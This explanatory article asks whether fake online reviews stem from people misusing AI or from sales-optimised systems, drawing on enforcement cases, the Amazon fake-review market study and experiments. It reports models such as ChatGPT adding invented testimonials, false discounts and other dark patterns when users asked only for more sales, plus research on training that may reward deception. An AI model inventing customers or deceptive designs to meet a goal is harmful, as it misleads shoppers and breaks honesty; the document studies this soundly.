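# Do deceptive review tactics come from people misusing AI tools or from sales-optimising systems themselves?

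## What does it mean to say that an AI system faked a review by itself?

Shoppers trust online reviews because they seem to come from earlier customers with nothing to sell, and fake reviews exploit that trust. Sellers were inventing satisfied customers, or paying real people to pose as them, long before the current generation of AI. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, banned the trade in such reviews in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). In a footnote quoted by the law firm ZwillGen, the FTC warns that AI tools let "bad actors" generate realistic fakes "quickly and cheaply". In the case it describes, a person decides to deceive and uses AI to write the review.

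Another account now in circulation is that a system set to raise sales "learns" to write fake reviews because they work, with no dishonest person involved. The trade publication PYMNTS comes close to this view in *AI Breaks Its Own Code to Win*, which opens with AI systems that deceive "not by design" and then puts AI-generated fake reviews among the commercial consequences. The headline of Heise's *Generated online stores* reads "AI deceives customers with false discounts and reviews", but the study behind it concerned models that build web pages, not a system trained on sales. The research people most often cite for the "learning" part is *Moloch's Bargain*, in which Stanford researchers El and Zou (2025) used the preferences of simulated buyers to train language models that wrote sales pitches, not reviews.

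The popular claim combines four claims: nobody asked for the fake review, the pursuit of sales produced it, training made the system more deceptive, and all this happens in real shops. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Fake reviews and other falsehoods

A fake review is a review or testimonial that passes for a customer's experience when the experience did not occur, or when the account is not that customer's own. Regulators define it similarly. *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a review that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". Under the American rule, which the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) reproduces in full, a review can misrepresent that the reviewer exists, that the reviewer used the product, or what the reviewer's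 experience of it was. The rule covers consumer reviews, which appear on sites that collect and display them, and testimonials, which are advertising messages that readers are likely to take for a customer's opinion. A star rating counts as a review even if it has no text.

Neither definition depends on whether a person or an AI wrote the review. A buyer can dictate her honest opinion to a chatbot and post the tidied version without faking a review, while a shopkeeper can fake one by hand by inventing a customer. Counting AI-written reviews therefore does not measure how many reviews are fake.

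A misrepresentation is a false or unsupported claim that a seller makes about a product in its own voice, such as a false claim that a lamp uses half the power of any rival. Such a claim can be illegal. Under the test in the FTC's Policy Statement on Deception, which the FTC (2016) later restated, a representation is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and if it is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. Fake reviews can meet the same test, but they also require somebody or something to attribute an experience falsely to a customer. Evidence that a model exaggerates a lamp's efficiency therefore does not show that it would invent a customer to praise the lamp.

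A shop can also deceive customers with genuine reviews, by hiding complaints or by moving praise for one product onto another product's page, which the CMA calls catalogue abuse. Software that only ranks reviews could end up deceiving customers too, by burying the bad ones, if its owner tuned it for sales.

### Models, agents and objectives

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from a very large amount of earlier writing. This process does not guarantee that a fluent sentence is true. The CMA's report *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) notes that such models can "hallucinate", meaning they produce false information as though it were fact.

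In its simplest use, a model answers a request and stops. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as editing a shop page or messaging customers, to pursue a goal. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, similarly distinguishes systems that respond to queries from systems that assess goals, plan and act. An agent's action space is the set of things it is technically able to do. An agent that can change prices but cannot publish text cannot fake a review, however strongly it is instructed to sell.

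The objective is the quantity that people tell or train a system to raise, such as sales, profit, the average rating, or conversion (the share of visitors who buy or take some other wanted action). The person or firm that deploys the system, called the operator, can supply an objective in the prompt (the written instructions that the model receives) without changing the model itself. Fine-tuning, by contrast, is further training that changes the model's internal numbers, so the model may respond differently afterwards even to identical instructions.

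El and Zou used a kind of fine-tuning that shows how buyers' preferences can get into a model. The model receives a product description and writes two competing pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each a language model playing a character, read both pitches and pick one. The researchers keep the pitch that the majority preferred, together with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and train the model to make that text more probable when given the same description. In a second version, the model also learns to predict what the customers said about the pitches. The customers don't see the product description, so this selection step can't directly reward accuracy, and a pitch with an appealing but false detail can win.

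### One lamp, four routes

Suppose a small shop's page for a reading lamp carries this review: "Five stars. I read by it every night and my headaches have gone. Marta K." No Marta K. ever bought the lamp. The review could have come about in at least four ways.

In *instructed fabrication*, the seller asks a chatbot to write a five-star review as if from a customer who reads at night, then pastes it onto the page.

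*Unrequested fabrication* occurs when a model invents reviews in response to an honest request. A seller supplies photographs and measurements and asks the model to build a product page, without mentioning reviews and perhaps without mentioning sales. The model returns a page that includes invented customer reviews, one of them attributed to Marta K. A plausible explanation is that shop pages usually have a review section, so the model filled it in along with the rest of the page. The seller then publishes the page, possibly without having read the reviews.

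In *goal-driven deception*, the seller uses an agent with access to the shop and prompts it to raise the lamp's sales by the end of the month. Nobody has trained the model further or mentioned reviews. The agent plans and carries out its own steps, one of which is inventing Marta K.

*Learned deception* takes longer to arise. The seller, or more probably the company that supplies her software, fine-tunes a model on records of which pages sold. The model seldom invented customers before this training, but the pages where it did happened to sell better, so the training made such pages more likely. The model now invents Marta K. when the seller asks for an ordinary page. A case counts as learned deception only if training on sales, or on buyers' approval, raised the rate of deception above its level before training. A procedure like El and Zou's can only reward text that the model already produces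 occasionally, so the first fake must have had a cause other than this training.

| Origin | Who chose the goal | Who chose the tactic | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed fabrication | The seller | The seller | The tool wrote the review, the seller posted it |
| Unrequested fabrication | The seller, who wanted a finished page | The model | The model wrote the review, the seller posted the page |
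| Goal-driven deception | The seller, through the prompt | The agent | The agent wrote and posted the review |
| Learned deception | Whoever set the training objective, seller or supplier | The model, after training had favoured the tactic | The model wrote the review, the seller or an agent posted it |

Saying that a model or agent "chose" a tactic means only that the tactic appeared in its output although nobody's instructions included it. It does not imply that the system meant to deceive anyone.

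Real cases will be messier than the table. The CMA treats submitting, commissioning and publishing a fake review as separate acts, and different parties can perform them. A seller who reads Marta's words on the generated page, knows that she has no such customer and leaves them up has adopted the tactic, even though it was not her idea. Goal-driven and learned deception can also occur together, when a model fine-tuned on sales receives a prompt telling it to sell. Only a comparison with the same model before fine-tuning, under the same prompt, would show how much the fine-tuning added to the deception.

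Reading the review doesn't help to tell these histories apart, because its text is identical on all four pages. Even a perfect detector of machine writing wouldn't help, because a machine wrote it every time. The histories differ in what the seller typed, what goal the agent received and how the model behaved before anyone fine-tuned it. Shoppers see none of this, and investigators can test for the review's origin only if somebody kept the records.

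### Why "misuse or optimisation" is not a strict choice

Asking whether fake reviews come from misuse or from optimisation suggests that the culprit is either a dishonest person or a runaway machine. Selmer Bringsjord, who directs an AI laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, gave PYMNTS a finer division. He named the limits of deep learning (the technique behind today's language models), human deceivers who exploit AI tools, and the possible arrival of fully autonomous systems with their own goals. His division is better, but it omits the case that matters most for the lamp, where an agent with no goal of its own invents Marta K. as a way to meet the seller's goal of raising sales.

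Google DeepMind (2020) described a closely related pattern called "specification gaming", which is behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of its examples is a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies the answers. A seller who asks for more sales, and leaves unsaid that they should be honest ones, is in the same position as the person offering that reward. But the label fits only if she would have objected to the Marta K. review. If she would have been happy with it, the agent delivered what she wanted without her having to ask.

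Her position can also change over time. Suppose she notices in March that the agent invents customers, but still hasn't changed its instructions in April. The tactic originated in the system, but by April she is using a tool that she knows will fake reviews, which is hard to distinguish from misuse. "By itself" can therefore describe where the tactic came from, but it cannot mean that no person had a part in the result. The phrase also doesn't settle who is legally responsible. *Agentic AI and consumers* says that businesses are responsible for how they treat consumers, whether they use people or AI systems to deal with them.

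### What each kind of evidence can establish

Evidence on these questions comes in four kinds. One is enforcement records, which are the letters, complaints and orders that regulators and courts produce. Their great strength is that they deal with real firms and customers, and they sometimes preserve the instructions a person gave. Some carry less weight than others. In its warning letter of December 2025, the FTC told a company that staff had "reason to believe" it broke the rule, but added that this was not a formal determination. The records are also a skewed sample, because investigators need a person or firm to pursue, and a seller's written request for five-star reviews is much easier to put before a court than a change in a model's internal numbers. Even a large number of cases in which people gave instructions to fabricate reviews would therefore not show that the other routes are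 rare.

Controlled experiments are better at identifying causes. Researchers can run the same model with and without one element, such as a prompt instruction to maximise sales, and compare how often it invents customers. If nothing else changes, a reliable difference is due to that instruction. But the researchers wrote the prompt and decided what the model could do, so the rate they measure may not match the rate in ordinary shops.

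A simulation replaces the market, or the people in it, with a model of them. This lets researchers watch many rounds of selling without cheating anyone. Some simulations also include a before-and-after comparison, which makes them controlled experiments as well. El and Zou's work, which is on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, is both a simulation and a controlled experiment. Its weakness is that the buyers are artificial. El and Zou cite warnings that simulated people may misrepresent real behaviour, or that results may reflect the quirks of the simulation and little else. They also showed pairs of pitches to human participants. This checks whether people prefer the same pitches as the simulated buyers, but it cannot show what a deployed system does under pressure from refunds, complaints and platform rules.

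Anecdotes, such as a screenshot of a strange shop page or a business owner's story about an agent, are the weakest evidence of how often something happens. They usually don't include the prompt, so readers can't tell whether the fake review was the seller's idea. But an anecdote can be strong evidence that something has happened at least once. Complete logs of a deployed agent publishing a fake review, after an instruction that never mentioned reviews, would prove that this has happened in real use, which simulations can't do.

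## Who was behind the AI-written fake reviews that investigators have traced?

People were behind the fake reviews in every case where the public record shows how the reviews came about. In the records that mention AI, it wrote or varied the text, while people decided to use fake reviews and chose whose names would go on them. Sellers were also making money from fake reviews before ChatGPT existed, which supports the argument that misuse is to blame.

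### The trade before ChatGPT

Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers looked for people willing to praise their products. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) used the assistants' records to follow about 1,500 of those products. A typical seller asked a recruit to find the product on Amazon, buy it and leave a five-star review, then refunded the price through PayPal. For about 15% of products, the seller added a commission averaging a little over $6. Because the recruit had bought the product, Amazon labelled the review a verified purchase.

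After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average weekly rating rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5. Weekly reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. These figures don't isolate the effect of the reviews, because many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising in the same weeks. Some may also have timed their recruiting to a change in demand.

A purge at Amazon made a better estimate possible. In mid-March 2020 the company deleted reviews at a much higher rate than usual, so sellers who had recruited just before or during the purge got little for their money. Their products could serve as a control group:

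effect of fake reviews = (change in sales rank for products that recruited at other times) − (change in sales rank for products that the purge caught)

The subtraction removes whatever the two groups had in common, including the price cuts and advertising that came with recruiting. He and his colleagues put the effect at about 16% of sales rank, a product's place in Amazon's order of bestsellers rather than a count of units sold. The estimate depends on four conditions. The purge must have hit products similar to those it spared and stopped the affected sellers from gaining fake reviews. The two groups must also have marketed their products alike, and their sales must have been moving in parallel beforehand. The researchers checked each condition against their data and concluded that it held. The journal version, *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), describes the causal effect on sales as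 large.

Eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers, average ratings had dropped from 4.4 stars to 4.1 and the share of one-star reviews had risen substantially. He and colleagues infer that most of the products were poor and that the fake reviews had hidden this from buyers.

Nobody in this market needed a language model, and the motive to fake reviews already existed. The expensive part of a convincing fake was paying a real person with an established account to buy the product, and a text generator can't supply that person.

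### The same fraud with and without AI

Two cases in Singapore nearly allow a comparison of the same fraud with and without AI. The first did not involve AI, as far as was reported. According to Mothership's *Loft Home Furnishing caught putting fake 5-star reviews on website, gets warning* (2024), a furniture retailer and two related businesses posted glowing reviews on the retailer's own website between November 2022 and August 2023. The reviews carried the initials of seven customers and real photographs of the furniture in their homes, without the customers' knowledge. After complaints, the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCCS, later CCS) opened an investigation. According to CCCS's *Loft Home Furnishing Caught Posting Fake Customer Reviews*, it closed the case with undertakings and warnings to the businesses and their owners.

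Quantum Globe, which owns the car-detailing brand Lambency Detailing, used ChatGPT to write fake customer reviews, according to the regulator CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025). The company took the names, vehicle registration numbers and car photographs of real customers, and had ChatGPT generate text to match the service each had received. It then submitted the reviews, with five stars, through a QR code that the car-sales platform Sgcarmart provided for feedback. The code let people leave a review without an existing account at Sgcarmart, Facebook or Google. The company admitted posting fake reviews for two years.

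The company chose to seek a better rating by posing as customers, decided which customers to impersonate and where to post, and left only the wording to the chatbot. CCCS did not publish the prompts, so the exact request is unknown, but the company had the chatbot fabricate customised reviews on its instructions.

ChatGPT's text may have described the work accurately, since it was based on services the customers had really received. The reviews were fake because the company submitted them in the names of people who had not written them. Loft Home had done the same without a chatbot. ChatGPT presumably made the writing faster, and CCCS found mass postings of suspicious five-star reviews on certain dates, but a determined employee could have typed them.

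The remedies were also directed at people. Quantum Globe undertook to stop the practice, remove the fake reviews and notify customers whose details it had used between October 2024 and January 2025. Its director personally undertook not to engage in unfair practices or help any business under his control to do so. The firm promised "stricter guidelines" for its future communications in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *CCCS takes action against car groomer Lambency Detailing*.

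### A service with a hundred clients

On 30 September 2026 the same regulator announced its largest fake-review investigation so far by number of businesses. The Straits Times' *Competition watchdog takes action against fake review provider, 45 businesses* reports the regulator's statement that two websites, BuyReviewSG and GetReviewSG, had sold fake reviews to about 100 businesses. Julian Tung Yan Kai, the sole director of the company Reputifly, ran both sites and had started the service in or before 2023.

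This operation used far more software than Lambency did, so it is a harder test of the claim that deceptive tactics come from people. The table lists the decisions separately from the work.

| Step | Who decided | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for a particular Google rating | The client | A calculator worked out how many five-star reviews the target required |
| Buy a package of reviews for periodic posting | The client | Nothing reported |
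| Make the reviews look authentic | The provider | Generative AI varied style and sentence structure, added Singaporean details and introduced natural imperfections |
| Borrow details from real reviews | The provider, who offered this in a dashboard | The dashboard drew on the client's existing four- and five-star Google reviews |
| Settle the final text | The client, who could edit it | The AI supplied the draft |
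| Post the reviews | The provider, who recruited and paid people on Telegram | The dashboard helped to manage and track the reviews |
| Replace reviews that platforms removed | The provider, who offered replacements | Nothing reported |

The calculator is the component that most resembles a system pursuing a rating objective, but its task needs only school algebra. If a business has *n* reviews averaging *r* stars and wants an average of *t*, the number of extra five-star reviews it needs is

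*k* = *n*(*t* − *r*) / (5 − *t*)

A restaurant with 80 reviews averaging 4.1 would need 100 more five-star reviews to reach 4.6. The client decides to get those reviews dishonestly and takes the target to a website that sells fake ones. A program that calculates the target has no part in that decision.

More was left to the text generator, which must have supplied many small details. Some of the reviews described a customer's initial doubts before turning to praise, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether Tung asked for this or the model introduced it. Either way, the model was generating fake reviews on request, so at most it determined how to make them persuasive.

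The service still paid people to post. That fits the pattern in the Amazon market, where credible accounts cost more than review text, but it also exposed the service to platforms' defences. The recruits were told to avoid duplicate reviews, which might give them away. Lianhe Zaobao's *45商家买假评论 竞消委采取执法行动*, a report in Singapore's main Chinese-language newspaper, adds that the provider would replace up to 30% of a client's purchased reviews if platforms took them down.

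The first phase of the investigation covered 47 of the clients, and 45 admitted buying fake reviews. Lianhe Zaobao reported that some or all of those reviews had appeared online. Tung admitted aiding and abetting the practice by generating the content, recruiting and paying the reviewers, and making the reviews look authentic. One buyer, the restaurant Burma Social, told its Instagram followers "we regret our conduct", according to Stomp's *Tanjong Pagar restaurant Burma Social apologises for buying fake positive reviews*.

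These admissions come from a settlement with a regulator, not a trial, and a business that signs has little reason to dispute the details. But 45 businesses would be unlikely to admit buying something that a program had produced without their involvement. The other two firms refused the regulator's terms. On 20 November, Legal 500's *Singapore’s Watchdog Takes Action Against Fake Review Provider And 45 Businesses* (2026) said that the investigation of those firms was continuing, as was a second phase covering further businesses.

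### Other cases, with and without a visible role for AI

For CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post*, a reporter answered listings in late 2025 on the online marketplace Carousell that offered S$1 to S$2 per review. The conversation moved to Telegram, where within minutes a supplier told her exactly what to post. As "Jackson", she praised a law firm for keeping him informed about his case. As "Sam", she thanked a funeral home for its service to him and a fictional wife. Over a month she identified six businesses that had paid for such reviews, several of which had many one-star reviews. The suppliers dictated the text on orders from the businesses, but CNA did not establish whether they wrote it themselves or generated it with AI.

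Alton Chua, who studies user-generated content at Nanyang Technological University, told CNA that businesses in a competitive trade may see fake reviews as a quick and fairly cheap way to attract customers, and that rivals then feel pressure to follow. Generative AI, on his account, has made it easier to act on that existing temptation, because large volumes of convincing reviews are now "almost costless".

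American and British enforcement has produced more cases but much less public information about AI. The FTC sent its first warning letters under the new review rule to ten companies on 22 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. It did not name the companies, so outsiders can't examine how their reviews came about. In the UK, the CMA looked at more than 100 businesses in July 2025 and found that over half lacked an adequate policy on fake reviews. It opened investigations into five businesses in March 2026, according to *Fake reviews you could be fined even if innocent* by the law firm Cripps. The published grounds for those investigations do not depend on who or what wrote the reviews.

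The FTC has also pursued a toolmaker, Rytr, over an AI writing assistant that produced genuine-sounding text. The commissioners split three to two on the case, according to Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum Fake Reviews Edition*.

### Why the share of AI-written reviews can't settle the question

A count of machine-written reviews may not be a better guide than a handful of cases, because the share of reviews written by AI can differ greatly from the share that are fake. People can use AI to write genuine reviews, and fake reviews can be written without it, as the Loft Home reviews apparently were.

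In an invented example, a site carries 1,000 reviews. Honest customers used AI to tidy up 90 of them, and sellers used it to write 60 fakes. Sellers wrote another 40 fakes by hand. A perfect AI detector would flag 15% of the reviews, while 10% would be fake. It would be a mistake to report the 15% as the rate of AI fakery, because only 6% of the reviews would be both fake and AI-written.

Real detectors are also imperfect. Chua told CNA that AI-generated reviews are now almost indistinguishable from genuine ones and rarely contain a definitive giveaway.

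Deletion rates don't measure how many reviews are fake either, since a platform can miss fakes and remove honest reviews. In the Amazon study, the company eventually deleted about 43% of reviews on products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers, and 23% on comparison products whose sellers the researchers had not seen recruiting.

Even an accurate count of AI-written fake reviews would not show who or what was behind them. A steep rise could equally mean that more sellers are asking chatbots for fake reviews or that shop software has started inventing customers without being asked. The Singapore cases are more informative than any such percentage because they show what people asked for.

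### AI shoppers as a new audience

Fake ratings may now influence AI tools as well as people. Marcus Ho, founder of a digital marketing agency, told CNA that businesses may increasingly buy reviews to improve how their brands appear in tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

In November 2026 a practitioner writing in Search Engine Journal tested how AI shoppers respond to ratings by sending nine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 6,156 shopping trips for Christmas presents. On each trip the model could search made-up listings, ask the author a question, and buy. In 3,240 trips one of the ten listings was an obvious fake, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the other listings' prices.

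The models bought the fake 37% of the time, ranging from none in 360 trips for Claude Opus to 60% for Claude Haiku. They bought it more often when it was listed first, on 65% of those trips compared with 34% of the rest. On 315 occasions a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and on 137 of those it still bought the fake.

The fake had both the best rating and by far the lowest price, so the 37% figure combines the effects of both. Price clearly mattered, since the models chose the fake 53% of the time when the author asked for the best value, compared with 19% when the author stated no preference.

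The effect of ratings is clearer in the trips without the fake. The ordinary listings were identical except for one feature each, such as a discount, an award or a refund offer. The listing with the higher rating, 4.9 stars, got 78% of purchases, and the one with a genuinely lower price got 16%.

This is one practitioner's test, run over two days on invented products. It used the models directly, not through the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude apps, which may add their own checks. It varied the rating and the number of reviews, so it can't show whether an invented testimonial would persuade a model. Still, if the result holds up elsewhere, a seller has reason to inflate a rating even when no human will look at it. An AI agent told to raise sales would have the same reason, so evidence that fake ratings work can't show whether a person or an agent was responsible for a particular one.

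### What investigators are likely to miss

The cases in the files came to light in ways that favour the discovery of human culprits. Real customers prompted both the Loft Home and the Lambency investigations after fake reviews appeared under their initials or names. When the customer is invented, as Marta K. was, there is nobody to complain that their name was misused. FoodNavigator-USA's *FTC warns about ‘fake reviews’ in letters that could portend enforcement push* (2026) reports that the FTC's letters also drew partly on consumer complaints. Shoppers may complain about a review that looks false, but they will seldom know what produced it.

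Investigators look for people and payments. JD Supra's *5 Star Analysis FTC Investigating Fake Google + Yelp Reviews* lists what the FTC requested in one inquiry: the sellers of the reviews, purchase dates, payment records, contracts with marketing companies and the identity of everyone who wrote a review. These requests make sense for investigating a service like BuyReviewSG. But if a shop's AI agent had invented customers without being asked, the shop would have no supplier, payment or contract to disclose, and its owner might truthfully say that nobody there had written any reviews.

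Google's undertakings to the CMA also require it to sanction UK businesses that boost their ratings with fake reviews and the people who write them. CCS has invited other providers and buyers to come forward, but they can only admit to fakes they know about.

Case records may also be wrong about how the fake reviews originated. Singapore's law treats posting false reviews as an unfair practice, so once a firm admits posting them, the regulator has little need to find out whether the firm or its software came up with them. If a shop published a generated page without noticing the invented testimonials, the record could look much like Lambency's.

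Some methods are less prone to this bias. The algorithms that helped expose Lambency detected mass postings on certain dates, and would presumably detect a similar burst from an agent. Investigators would still need the prompts and logs to find out who or what started it. CCS told CNA that fake-review cases are difficult to detect and investigate even when the culprits are people.

Investigators' records could greatly understate how often AI agents fake reviews unasked. Suppose, hypothetically, that people order 10,000 fake reviews and AI agents produce another 1,000 that nobody asked for. If investigators trace 1% of the ordered reviews and 0.01% of the others, they will have about 100 cases against people and most likely none in which an agent acted unasked, just as they would if no agent had ever faked a review.

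## Do language models invent customer reviews that nobody asked for?

Yes, at least the models of 2024 did. In the most direct experiment so far, ChatGPT added invented testimonials to shop pages that none of its users had asked for. It did so only after they had asked it to increase sales or newsletter sign-ups, and no real shoppers saw the pages. Investigators would probably miss reviews that arise this way, but experimenters have a record of every prompt.

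### Twenty web pages for a sneaker shop

For *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 people online to build web pages with the free version of ChatGPT. This version ran GPT-4o and switched to a smaller model when a user reached the usage limit. The participants worked for an imaginary small company that sold well-known sneaker brands and a shoe of its own, "The Schu". Ten had ChatGPT build a product catalogue, and the other ten had it build a check-out page with a newsletter sign-up.

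Each participant then asked ChatGPT for two rounds of changes. The catalogue group had to make customers more likely to choose The Schu, and the check-out group had to get more people to sign up. Participants wrote the requests in their own words, along the lines of "we need to get more people to buy our product". After the first revision, one participant complained that the site was "still not performing as we expected sales-wise" and asked ChatGPT to make a purchase even more likely.

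The researchers kept only conversations with neutral prompts. They excluded any in which the participant named a page element such as a button, told ChatGPT to add or highlight something, or used a word such as "force". A conversation in which the participant typed "add some five-star reviews" would have been excluded.

Krauß and her colleagues then compared each participant's first and last pages, looking for dark patterns, which are interface designs that mislead or pressure users. The table gives some of their counts.

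| Pattern | In the 20 first pages | In the 20 final pages |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements or testimonials | 0 | 11 |
| Discounts, possibly false | 0 | 18 |
| Limited-time messages | 0 | 11 |
| Low-stock messages | 0 | 7 |
| Visual emphasis on one option | 4 | 17 |

The figure of 11 testimonials counts individual appearances, so at most 11 of the 20 final pages had one. The shop did not exist, so none of them came from a real customer. Fourteen of the first pages had no dark patterns, whereas every final page had at least one and the average was five. One catalogue began with a single pattern, a banner that moved up and down to catch the eye. By the end it had nine, including fake reviews, low-stock warnings and an invented comparison with rival shoes.

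Most of the behaviour in this study is closer to goal-driven deception under the distinctions drawn for the Marta K. review, though the study is usually presented as showing what ChatGPT does unprompted. Users set the goal of more sales or sign-ups, and ChatGPT invented customers as one way to reach it. Its explanations also linked the invented customers to that goal. For example, it wrote to one participant that reviews and testimonials would "reduce buyer hesitancy". A model's explanation isn't a reliable guide to what caused its output, but here it agrees with the timing.

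The timing is not conclusive either, because no group asked for two rounds of changes without a sales or sign-up goal. Part of the increase may have come from repeated revision. A user who keeps asking for a better shop page tends to get a longer one, which has more room for a review section.

The zero in the first column also doesn't show that models never invent reviews for an ordinary page. Reviews would be odd on a check-out page, so only the ten catalogues were likely places for them. If models normally invented reviews in one catalogue out of ten, a set of ten catalogues would still have none about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

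Some participants may also have approved the tactic without coming up with it themselves. ChatGPT sometimes listed ideas before it wrote any code, and participants were free to choose among its suggestions. A participant could have read "add customer reviews" in such a list and told ChatGPT to go ahead.

### The missing warnings

Sixteen of the 20 conversations contained no warning or remark about using the results. Krauß and colleagues found only faint hints in the other four and counted just one as a disclaimer. In that one, ChatGPT said a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions". ChatGPT advised another participant, whose page had fake reviews, to "adjust the review text to reflect actual customer feedback if available".

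OpenAI's usage policy at the time prohibited generating false online engagement, such as fake reviews. After the study, the researchers asked ChatGPT to invent entirely new kinds of deceptive design, and it displayed a warning before producing eight of them. This was a single trial, but it suggests that the word "deceptive" triggered the safeguard, rather than the deception itself.

Most of the users (seventeen) said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their page. Nine rated the morality of the design positively, five neutrally and six negatively. In the quoted answers, three people mention the invented reviews. One called them "not moral at all", and another objected to the false number of reviews and the false overall rating. The third considered the page legitimate but noted that it "invents fake reviews".

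Seventeen participants also said that the person who wrote the prompts should be responsible for the consequences, so most accepted responsibility for pages whose contents few of them had questioned. They might have been more careful with a real shop, where a false claim could cost them money or bring a complaint. Krauß and colleagues acknowledge that the fictional setting may have made participants less engaged with the ethics.

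### Claude and Gemini with the same prompts

To see whether the problem was limited to ChatGPT, the researchers gave the prompts from five of the conversations to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They counted 22 dark patterns in Claude's final pages and 5 in Gemini's, compared with 30 in ChatGPT's originals. Testimonials appeared twice each in Claude's and ChatGPT's pages and never in Gemini's.

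Five conversations are too few to rank the models, so they don't support Heise's report that the OpenAI and Anthropic models "cheat particularly often". Three of the five were chosen because ChatGPT had produced the most dark patterns in them, which inflates its total. Gemini sometimes described a change without making it in the code, so its pages may contain fewer dark patterns than it recommended. Its advice included social proof, the marketing term for showing that other people have already bought or approved of something.

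Claude was the only model to give an explicit ethical and legal warning. It did so in one conversation, after adding "several aggressive tactics" to raise sign-ups. The comparison shows that invented testimonials were not unique to ChatGPT, but it gives very little evidence of how common they were.

### A thousand shop components

*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a much larger experiment, found many dark patterns but reported no fake testimonials. Models produced 1,296 separate parts of shop pages, such as a search box, a shopping cart or a banner with current deals. Four designers labelled the 1,080 parts in the first of two studies, working in rotating pairs plus one who checked everything. They found at least one dark pattern in 55.8% of these parts and two or more in 30.6%.

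The four models in that study were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3. Each received the same basic request, with or without extra instructions about whose interests to serve. The business version of these instructions listed nine goals, beginning with "Maximize sales and revenue". A second study tested instructions that might reduce the deception, using two of the models and six of the parts.

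| Extra instruction | Study | Share with a dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | First, 360 parts | 52.5% |
| Good usability | First, 360 parts | 46.7% |
| Business goals | First, 360 parts | 68.3% |
| None | Matching subset of the first, 72 parts | 54.2% |
| Avoid deceptive design | Second, 72 parts | 48.6% |
| Avoid it, with a definition | Second, 72 parts | 45.8% |
| Respect human values | Second, 72 parts | 38.9% |

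The evidence that business goals raised the rate is strong, because the rest of the request stayed the same and a difference of almost 16 points across 360 parts is too large to put down to chance. The evidence that the human-values instruction lowered it is weaker. This instruction told the models to protect users' welfare, privacy and informed consent, among other things. The rate fell by about 15 points, but with only 72 parts per instruction, the differences among the prompts were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). Chen and colleagues call this prompt the most effective, which is true of their sample but may not hold in a larger one.

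The 55.8% figure includes shop parts that did not lie to customers. Nearly two-thirds of the 1,061 instances were what the researchers call interface interference, such as a red button meant to create urgency or a sign-up form with no privacy policy. Adding business goals produced 210 more instances than giving no extra instruction, and interface interference accounted for 175 of them. The models responded to a request for sales mostly with bolder colours, stronger emphasis and missing information, some of which can mislead but none of which involves a made-up customer.

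Chen and colleagues report finding no endorsements that claimed other customers had approved a product. They think a testimonial does not fit naturally in an isolated part of a page, and that whole pages give models more room for one. This seems right, and it explains most of the difference between their result and the 11 testimonials in the sneaker experiment.

Still, their data may contain something close to fake reviews under another label. The designers recorded 24 cases, mostly in product lists, of items with high ratings and no indication of how many people had rated them. They objected to the missing number, but the scores themselves must have been made up, because the models had no customers whose ratings they could show. The request was for a list of products and didn't mention ratings. An average score implies that customers left ratings, which count as reviews, even though the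 score itself is not one person's review.

The count of 24 may miss some invented ratings, because a product list that showed an invented score with an invented number of reviewers would not have drawn this objection. However, the researchers had told the models to imitate a real shop and avoid "general placeholder text", which a model with no facts could hardly do without making some up. These scores are therefore weak evidence that models invent ratings unprompted, and the 72 parts for which the prompt explicitly requested user ratings are no evidence of it.

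### Imitation as the cause

Krauß and colleagues attribute the testimonials to the models' training data, the explanation suggested for Marta K. earlier. Shop pages usually quote happy customers, so a model that writes a shop page does the same. Kosch (2026) proposed a workshop on the same idea in *The AI Accomplice*, but he is one of Krauß's co-authors, so his proposal isn't independent support.

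The web does offer examples of deceptive selling. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) reported on a crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites, and Krauß and her colleagues cite its estimate that at least 11.1% of them contained dark patterns. Some shops had bought ready-made tools for deceiving customers. A plug-in for the shop software WooCommerce promised that it "will create fake orders of the selected products", and a firm called Boost explained its own fake orders on a page titled "Fake it till you make it". These tools faked purchases rather than reviews, but they show that shops were automating invented customers before language models could write a web page, and that people had chosen the tactic each time.

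However, a model can learn to invent testimonials even from honest examples. If every testimonial on the web came from a real customer, a model trained on it would still learn that shop pages have testimonials. It would then write some for a shop that had no customers yet, because it had copied the form of the page without the facts behind it. Removing known dark patterns from the training data, one of the remedies that Krauß and colleagues suggest, would not address this cause.

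The two experiments give the imitation account mixed support. If models simply reproduced what shops do, their deceptions should come in similar proportions. Chen and colleagues calculate that 91% of the instances on human-designed sites in the 2019 crawl were social engineering, the category that includes testimonials, countdowns and low-stock messages. The share was 14% among the model-written parts. This difference seems to count against imitation, but the comparison is rough because the designers could read each model's explanation of why it chose a colour, and a crawl of human-made shops provides no such explanation. In the sneaker experiment, where ChatGPT wrote entire pages, social engineering made up more than half of the instances in the final versions.

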